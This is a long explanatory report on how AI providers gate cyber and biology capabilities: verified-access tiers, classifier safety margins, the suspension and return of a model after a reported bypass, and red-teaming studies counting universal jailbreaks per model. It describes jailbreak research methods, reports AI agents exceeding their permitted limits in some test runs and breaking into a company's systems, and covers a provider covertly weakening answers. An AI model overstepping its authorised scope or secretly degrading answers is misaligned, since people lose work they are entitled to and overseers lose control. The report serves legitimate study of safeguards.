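OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that could work alone for hours or even days. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could lead to a repair or an attack. Classifiers watched for suspicious cyber activity, and OpenAI warned that they might hinder legitimate security work. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce that friction, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models.

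In April, OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It argued that risk depends on the model but also on the user, the evidence that they are trustworthy and the level of access they get. It wanted to replace manual decisions with objective criteria, such as identity checks, because it did not think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

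OpenAI can switch off a classifier for a verified user's account, but the model will still refuse what it was trained to refuse. The company therefore trained separate models that refuse less, beginning with GPT-5.4-Cyber in April.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removed the outer screening from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defensive work. Daybreak Red added models trained for security research, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login check or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

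Nearly all of the difference on these requests came from retraining the model rather than from removing the outer screening. OpenAI drew the test from the most sensitive security work, so the 2.0% does not measure how much Blue helps with everyday tasks such as analysing malware. The 95.0% gives an idea of what Red users can get. For instance, GPT-5.6-Cyber will write a tool that decrypts a Mac user's browser cookies without the usual permission prompt, which a tester might need but a data thief would also want.

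### Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

By April 2026, Anthropic had two cyber programmes. Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, to secure critical software, and Anthropic restricted access to the model. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) reports that the Cyber Verification Program arrived with Claude Opus 4.7. Under this programme, Anthropic relaxed the cyber safeguards on a model that anyone could buy.

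Approval covers particular purposes. In September 2026, Anthropic told one successful applicant by email that it had adjusted the safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described" (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026).

In October, Anthropic extended the verification programme to its newer Mythos models and divided it into three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks. The extension allowed independent researchers with a paid plan and a passport to apply to use one of Mythos Preview's successors about six months after that model's release.

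The table compares the two companies' rules at the end of November and the beginning of December 2026, as OpenAI's Daybreak guide and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describe them.

| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Blue: adults and organisations. Red: organisations only, though some individuals have access as exceptions | Defense: individuals and organisations with paid access. Red Team and Specialized: organisations only |
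| Proof | Individuals: identity check and a hardware security key. Organisations: details of their security capabilities and intended work | Individuals: photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Organisations: registration details and security controls, plus evidence of testing work for higher tiers |
| What approval unlocks | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: fewer refusals on more models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | Defensive, offensive or critical-infrastructure work, depending on the tier |
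| Monitoring and retention | OpenAI monitors use. Approval does not include zero data retention | Anthropic requires retention and human review of automated flags, with exemptions for some organisations |
| How users lose access | Individuals: dropping an eligible plan, account security or hardware key | Violating policy or serving outside customers without approval. Exceeding a seat limit suspends access |

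Neither company lets approved customers freely share their access. Otherwise, a verified firm could build a public chatbot that gave thousands of unverified people the restricted capabilities. Anthropic will separately approve a security firm to do client work if the firm's own staff operate the model and review the results. It does not yet approve products that let outside customers prompt the model themselves.

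Approval also doesn't remove every safeguard. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in all three tiers, and it warns approved users that classifiers may still block some permitted work. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so an approved user has to enable it for the requests that need it.

### GPT-6 Astra and its tiers

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra could develop working exploits for unknown flaws and attack well-defended targets. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported that the company was pausing activities related to the model to address this. OpenAI released Astra in September, after rating its cyber capability Critical, the highest level in its framework. The public version refused advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the fuller capabilities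 to a small group of testers.

Most verified defenders were not in that group. OpenAI explained in its November troubleshooting guide that, on Astra, Blue users got standard safeguards and only Red access reduced refusals. It advised Blue users who wanted fewer refusals to choose GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. By the end of the month, OpenAI had made an exception for Blue users whose organisations also had Red approval, but it did not apply to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

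An individual who had passed an identity check and bought a hardware key therefore got the same refusals from OpenAI's flagship model as any other customer. In one of the company's tests, Astra with Blue access refused every task, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security research and gave to selected Red customers in November, completed 95% of the tasks. The same proof of identity thus gives a customer less access as models become more dangerous. This is a defensible way to limit risk, but "verified access" to a company's models may not include the one a defender most wants.

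### Why biology is harder to open up

Approval to use cyber capabilities does not give customers access to biology capabilities. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place in every tier of the verification programme and vets customers separately for exemptions from its weapons classifiers. OpenAI also began building a separate programme for the life sciences in 2025.

There are good reasons to keep cyber and biology access programmes separate. A penetration tester can show a contract from the system's owner, who can specify which machines are off limits, but nobody can give comparable permission for everyone a pathogen might infect. The provider has to judge the laboratory, its safety oversight and the researcher, and a single bad judgment could do far more harm than most break-ins. A biology programme may therefore need to keep more content blocked for verified users than a cyber programme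 does.

### Blocking countries and companies

A provider can also control access more crudely, by refusing everyone in a country or companies under certain ownership. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and will not approve applicants where it is unavailable. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, OpenAI was also tightening restrictions on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions" in 2026.

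OpenAI had a verification requirement before these programmes began. In 2025, it started requiring organisations to verify their identity before using its latest models through the API. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected OpenAI to accept government photo ID only from permitted countries, and suggested that one purpose was to block developers in hostile countries.

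The case for such rules is that a government may be able to force a company to share its access even if the company has passed an identity check. Ownership rules can also cover a company's subsidiary in a permitted country, if the provider can find out who controls it. But a regional block excludes a hospital's security team along with the country's intelligence service, and it doesn't stop a criminal with a passport from a permitted country. Resellers can also get around the block, as Anthropic found with the proxy services that supply Claude in China.

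Governments may also influence approvals. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". A power company outside the US would therefore have to undergo a review involving American officials before it could use Claude for the most sensitive tests of its own grid.

### Stolen keys, borrowed accounts and insiders

Verified accounts are more valuable to thieves, so OpenAI required individual members to use hardware security keys, which they plug into a computer or tap against a phone. The secret that proves the owner's identity cannot leave the key, so a fake login page cannot copy it. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September 2026 but later gave existing users until 1 October. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must also pass a government ID check.

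Companies' software usually signs in with API keys, which a thief can copy. Anthropic made Defense Access users replace these keys at least every seven days, and planned to forbid long-lived keys in that tier from 15 December. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. The criminals who used one stolen Claude key for about three weeks would have needed at least two more under a seven-day limit. The limit would not have helped against the intruders who went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

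None of this prevents a verified user from lending out an account or misusing it. A hardware key works for anyone who has it and knows its PIN, if it has one. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's verification at the time checked organisations, not individual users, and argued that providers also needed to profile users' behaviour. Anthropic now caps Red Team Access at 75 people and Specialized Access at 25, and admits only members of the team named in the application. It also requires background checks in those tiers, but the organisation attests to them itself, so a careless firm could claim more checks than it carries out.

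OpenAI found a fault in its own verification process for individual Blue accounts, removed access from those affected and asked them to reapply. It apologised but did not say how many accounts were involved or whether anyone had misused them. OpenAI says on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that these measures will not prevent all misuse and are an addition to its other safeguards.

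Verifying a person also doesn't keep an AI agent within that person's authority. In OpenAI's tests without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber acted outside its permitted limits in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. An honest tester using the older model could have unintentionally attacked somebody else's system. Providers therefore still need to monitor use, even by people they trust completely.

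### Who gets in, and how long it takes

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, and sets no target for Specialized Access. In December 2026 it warned that Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published actual waiting times, the number of applications or the share it approves. In April, OpenAI said it was expanding its programme to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams. In November it again spoke of "thousands" of participants, so outsiders cannot tell how fast the programme grew.

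The missing figures matter because several of the rules favour established organisations. To get Red Team Access, an in-house team at a private company needs proof of a mature security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. It also needs certified testers, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic accommodates smaller testing firms, for which a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability can be enough. A firm without one can submit its business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Independent researchers cannot apply for this tier.

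OpenAI's criteria seem less objective than the company promised in its April principles. It now considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large security vendor can demonstrate more easily than a school's only IT technician. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In August, OpenAI extended Daybreak to partners including IBM, Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cisco. Starting with such firms is defensible because each protects many customers, but small organisations then depend on what the vendors choose to offer.

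Both companies also subsidise smaller defenders. OpenAI supports a $1 billion programme for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. Anthropic offered state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States up to $15 million in credits, with awards of up to $100,000 for smaller governments (Hoodline, 2026). The full amount would fund 150 awards of $100,000. Credits reduce the price of using a model but do not shorten the wait for approval, and a small team under attack may need help the same day.

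### Defenders' complaints

By August 2026, many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Later that month, David Bianco of Talos, Cisco's security research group, named the problem in *The safety penalty* (2026), arguing that each refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand while the attacker loses no time.

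Bianco's main example was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with a hosted model, but it refused, so they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and lost time. Bianco pointed out that Hugging Face had unusual expertise in running such models and that most organisations could not have switched so quickly. He advised security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready.

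That advice is sensible whatever one thinks of the safeguards. His other claim, that defenders were accepting restrictions without getting a better model in return, now seems weaker. He made it nine days before Astra's release. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same testing system. Those are the company's own results and do not include open-weight models, but they suggest that restricted models still gave approved users a considerable advantage. Cisco, one of those users, also sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in permissive tools. Bianco's criticism is more notable because it came from inside a Daybreak partner.

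Individual engineers describe smaller and more frequent obstacles. In April, one found that Claude Code refused to look for interesting patterns in the configuration options of Git, a common programming tool. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer says Claude Code found a security flaw in his product and was then stopped from making a one-line fix. He objected to handing over a passport and waiting days for permission, and used GLM 5.3, hosted in the EU, to confirm and fix the flaw.

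He wrote that applicants lose any exemption from data retention, but by early December Anthropic let organisations with an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models keep it for internal work. He also suggested, without evidence, that Anthropic might want regulation to keep out competitors. His complaint about the blocked repair is stronger. Anthropic tells customers that they do not need verification to review code and patch known issues, so if his account is accurate, the block was a false positive.

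Such users can switch to other models. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that security researchers were leaving American models for open ones, some of them Chinese. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a similar complaint from November by some researchers, who thought Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the refusals removed. If many honest researchers leave, the provider loses customers and has less legitimate traffic from which to learn what ordinary security work looks like.

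OpenAI has responded by offering more permissive models to more thoroughly vetted people. It presented GPT-5.6-Cyber as a response to researchers who had met persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed only 57.3% of the requests in its advanced test. In November it said it was also working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users. Anthropic acknowledges false positives and says it is still refining its safeguards. Both companies earn money from the access they grant and would bear some of the blame for an attack by a verified customer, so they have reasons both to loosen the rules and to keep them tight. If they published wrongful refusal rates for each tier, outsiders could check whether the defenders' complaints were leading to improvement.

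## June to August 2026: how one model's safeguards were changed after release

Providers rarely explain why they make a safeguard stricter or looser. Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented exception. Within two months of releasing it, Anthropic stopped secretly weakening some of the model's answers, tightened its cyber classifier and loosened its biology classifier. A US government order also took the model offline for almost three weeks.

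On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of Project Glasswing partners, while anyone could use Fable 5. The main reason for the split was the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a test in which models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's most capable public model.

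### Fallback to a weaker model

Fable 5 had new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one of them flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app told the user. Anthropic calls this fallback. API customers got a refusal with a reason unless they had opted in to fallback.

Fallback makes a false positive less harmful, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. It also gives a wrongdoer nothing new, since anyone could already ask Opus 4.8 the same question. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that more than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback. Biologists and security engineers probably encountered it far more often than average.

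The cyber safeguard combined a probe and a separate classifier in two stages, like the January 2026 system. In a test on flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, it flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build an exploit, but only after an average of 27 turns.

Testers found weaknesses before the release. In a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, its jailbreaks could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. In a public reward programme that tested similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, not Fable 5, participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks for single tasks but no universal one. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7.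 Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but did not claim that they were unbreakable.

The biology classifier was much cruder. It blocked almost all biology when Fable 5 launched, whereas Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about weapons. Anthropic had judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but much less clearly than earlier models. In one exercise, six biologists were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a specialist. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggested that the model could make up for missing expertise.

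Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could reliably distinguish dangerous biology from other biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic instead accepted a high rate of false positives.

### Blocked questions and hidden weakening

The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the request fell back to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

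Users were angrier about a hidden safeguard. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally risky systems without matching protections. It therefore made the model give worse answers, without telling the user, to requests about frontier AI development, such as how to build infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

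This could give people bad answers without their knowing it, like the quiet throttling that the Frontier Model Forum had warned about. Critics also feared that academic researchers could no longer measure the model's abilities properly. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research, and so increase its lead. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted on Interconnects that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters. He asked why it had not simply used a classifier for AI research as well.

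Late on 10 June, Anthropic agreed to do that. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and began sending such requests openly to Opus 4.8, warning that users might see more false positives. The restriction remained. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, calls the secrecy a serious mistake but considers the aim legitimate. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust. A drawback of visible fallback is that it shows a competitor which requests the provider has detected.

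### The order of 12 June

Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, had meanwhile found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Its researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined.

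On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and left its older models available.

Officials believed the bypass gave Fable 5's users the capabilities of Mythos, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). More broadly, the administration feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse such models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

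Anthropic said the government's letter contained no details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users on that basis. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new model if the government held every developer to the same standard. Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Anthropic still supported this power but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also thought the decision lacked clear rules.

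Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replied that some things mattered more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation", as quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The Pentagon had been in dispute with Anthropic for months over military uses of Claude, which made it harder for outsiders to tell how far security motivated the order.

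### The safety margin

Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 depend on classifiers that it deliberately sets to block a band of probably harmless requests, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this band the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin as much larger than in any earlier launch.

A larger margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Among 100,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, blocking every score above 2 would miss about 16 harmful requests and block about 2,300 harmless ones. Lowering the boundary to 1 would miss only about two harmful requests but block about 15,900 harmless ones. For each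 extra harmful request caught, the classifier would block about 1,000 more harmless ones.

Whether that is worth paying depends on what the missed requests could lead to. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four classes into which it sorts cyber requests:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power system | Block everything |
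| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, patching a known flaw, investigating a break-in | Allow |

Some prohibited requests are useful to defenders. Security teams, for example, regularly practise evading their own detection systems, but Anthropic judged that help with evasion benefits attackers far more. A penetration test belongs in the high-risk class because only the tester's authorisation distinguishes it from a crime. The one-line repair that Claude Code refused to make for a product engineer would count as benign.

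Anthropic considers a search for software flaws low-risk if other widely available models can easily find the same flaws, and high-risk if they cannot. It wants to block high-risk searches, but a request to check code for flaws can look the same in both cases, and nobody may know how obscure a flaw is until the model has found it. A high-risk search can also become low-risk when competitors release better models. Because a classifier cannot reliably tell the two kinds of search apart, Anthropic needs it to block uncertain requests too, which will inevitably include a lot of ordinary defensive work.

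### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic argues that the margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. It distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor. That is hard to reconcile with the findings of the UK institute, whose jailbreaks had sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps.

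The evidence about Amazon's bypass is better, because Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. Using the bypass to get those results would therefore have given an attacker no advantage over using a freely available model.

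This comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it does not show what would have happened if someone had used the same bypass on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it does not describe a test on such code. The government had given Anthropic no written evidence of Mythos-level results when it issued the order.

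A wide margin may have contributed to the dispute. The more harmless requests a provider blocks, the more ways there are to get past a safeguard without reaching anything dangerous. An official who hears only that researchers have bypassed the safeguards cannot tell whether the jailbreak exposed anything dangerous. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

### The conditions for returning

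Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, though too little to help an attacker. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 resists others.

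The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, also tested the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not say whether CAISI measured the 99% figure itself. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the restrictions, so if Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that had led to the order.

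The new classifier flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Programmers worldwide were interrupted more often because of a bypass that, in Anthropic's view, had revealed only routine defensive work.

On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Citing his letter, Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

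Anthropic's own list goes further. The company promised government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards built in response, and provide computing power for joint research. It opened a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks and began setting up a team to monitor the most important reporting channels around the clock.

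### Narrowing the biology classifier

On 7 August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguard. In its own tests, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and biology coursework, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks.

Anthropic had rewritten the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. A classifier that better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests can reduce both kinds of error, which moving the old classifier's boundary could not do. In the hypothetical example, suppose retraining raised the average score of harmful requests from 3 to 4. With the boundary at 2, the classifier would miss about two harmful requests and still block only about 2,300 harmless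 ones.

Anthropic says that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but does not say how often such requests were missed before or after the change. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback. Anthropic acknowledges that professional biologists therefore cannot yet use Fable 5 for research or drug development. Its solution for them is trusted access, and it has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program.

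By August, the fallback model was Claude Opus 5, a more capable successor to Opus 4.8, so each remaining false positive inconvenienced the user less than in June. But wrongdoers also get the more capable model, so whenever a provider upgrades its fallback model, it has to recheck that the new one is still weak enough.

### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic's actions depended on more than new evidence of weakness. The UK institute's jailbreak was arguably more worrying than Amazon's, yet Anthropic released Fable 5 while the institute was still testing. Amazon's report had a much greater effect because Amazon's chief executive took it to officials who could restrict the model. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic declined to make a fix when asked, then trained the same kind of fix under an export ban.

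Complaints led to changes fastest when the fix was simple. Anthropic took about a day to replace secret weakening with visible fallback, which it already used elsewhere. Narrowing the biology classifier, which required retraining, took 59 days from launch. Some of the people who objected to the secrecy were AI safety experts who usually sided with Anthropic, and the company's reputation depends partly on them.

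Commercial pressure gave Anthropic reasons both to tighten and to loosen its safeguards. Because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, it used an unusually strict biology classifier, and it later had a reason to relax that classifier because it wanted to sell the model to more people. The suspension cost Anthropic revenue just after it had filed for a stock market listing, which gave it a strong incentive to accept a stricter cyber classifier.

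Government pressure mostly favoured more blocking. Officials can point to a bypass as a danger to the country, whereas the harm from false positives is spread over thousands of users who each lose a little time. The suspension hurt defenders, though. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. A provider's safest response to a suspension order is to block more of the requests close to whatever worries officials, even if its own tests suggest that the extra blocking prevents little harm.

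## Mid-2026: how far safeguards differ between providers

Few developers explain their safeguards as fully as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so outsiders have trouble comparing safeguards across companies. The table shows what eight developers have disclosed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card published in July, is the source for all the entries on safety frameworks and for the last five companies' entries on risk tests. "None" means the company has no such document. "Undisclosed" means reviewers found little or nothing to assess, and a dash means there is no evidence either way.

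| Developer | Classifiers | Account monitoring | Identity checks | Tests of risks or safeguards | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons, cyber, distillation, AI development | Offline monitoring, bans, threat reports | For cyber access and some suspicious accounts | Human attacks, refusal rates, computing costs | Yes |
| OpenAI | Biology, cyber | Bans, threat reports, police referrals | For Daybreak, and for organisations using its latest models | Jailbreak tests, error rates of its biology monitor | Yes |
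| Google DeepMind | No firm commitment | Has described a distillation attack on Gemini | — | Almost nothing on misuse safeguards as of 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | Filters on prompts and answers | — | — | Risk tests with "gaping holes", in one reviewer's words | Yes |
| Meta | Misuse filters among its possible measures | — | — | Some risk tests, rewards for reported flaws | Yes |
| Mistral | — | — | — | Undisclosed | None |
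| Z.ai | — | — | — | Undisclosed | None |
| DeepSeek | — | — | — | Undisclosed | None |

A company with many dashes may still have good safeguards. The institute says it has trouble telling whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little about them. It sent all the companies a survey, which Z.ai answered but xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek did not. Outsiders can learn more by attacking the models directly.

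### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing. Institute staff posing as attackers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The effort needed to bypass safeguards against biological misuse differed widely between two models. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one leading model. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. The institute's figure of about 40 is the ratio of these two times. The institute expected a novice to take far longer than seven hours.

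This comparison covers only two systems, and the institute does not name them. The difference could mean that one company had improved or that the second model came from a more careful company.

The institute's other results point to large differences between companies. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some very recent models, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Testers also usually found it much easier to get help with other kinds of misuse than with biological misuse, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

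The institute attributes these gaps mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which of its models get the strongest protection. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, scores on a test of scientific reasoning accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

### FAR.AI's test of four developers

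FAR.AI, which had earlier tested ChatGPT Agent, published a comparison that names the models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through the developers' own APIs. They tested Gemini in the week of 29 June and the other three in the week of 13 July.

The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical information with little or no legitimate use, and the other half were less technical but openly harmful. Outside experts reviewed the more technical half and agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap more with industrial ones.

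First the researchers sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Fable 5 never helped. Sol and Gemini each helped with one request at least once. Grok, the weakest of the four, helped with 15 at least once but still refused nearly everything.

The researchers then combined 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attack variants. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500. A variant first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of another 24. The researchers ran the variants that passed both rounds on all 72 requests and called a variant universal if it succeeded on more than 75%. This screening saved money and probably missed few universal variants. A variant that truly works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first round, if its results on different requests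 are independent.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-built variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

Variants chosen by an expert worked far more often than random ones. On Grok, about 6% of the random variants worked, compared with 77% of the expert's choices. On Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert did not tailor the variants to any model, so a tester who focused on one model might do even better. The previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every variant.

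### Which subjects each provider blocks

The researchers also recorded how often the API rejected plain requests before the model generated anything, which shows some of the screening around each model. This table averages their results for the two kinds of request.

| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
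| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |

All four developers screened biology requests heavily, and random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of them. Only Anthropic and OpenAI blocked the cyber requests at this stage. Google was able to block dangerous requests, since it stopped nearly all of those about biology, but it stopped none of the plain requests about hacking.

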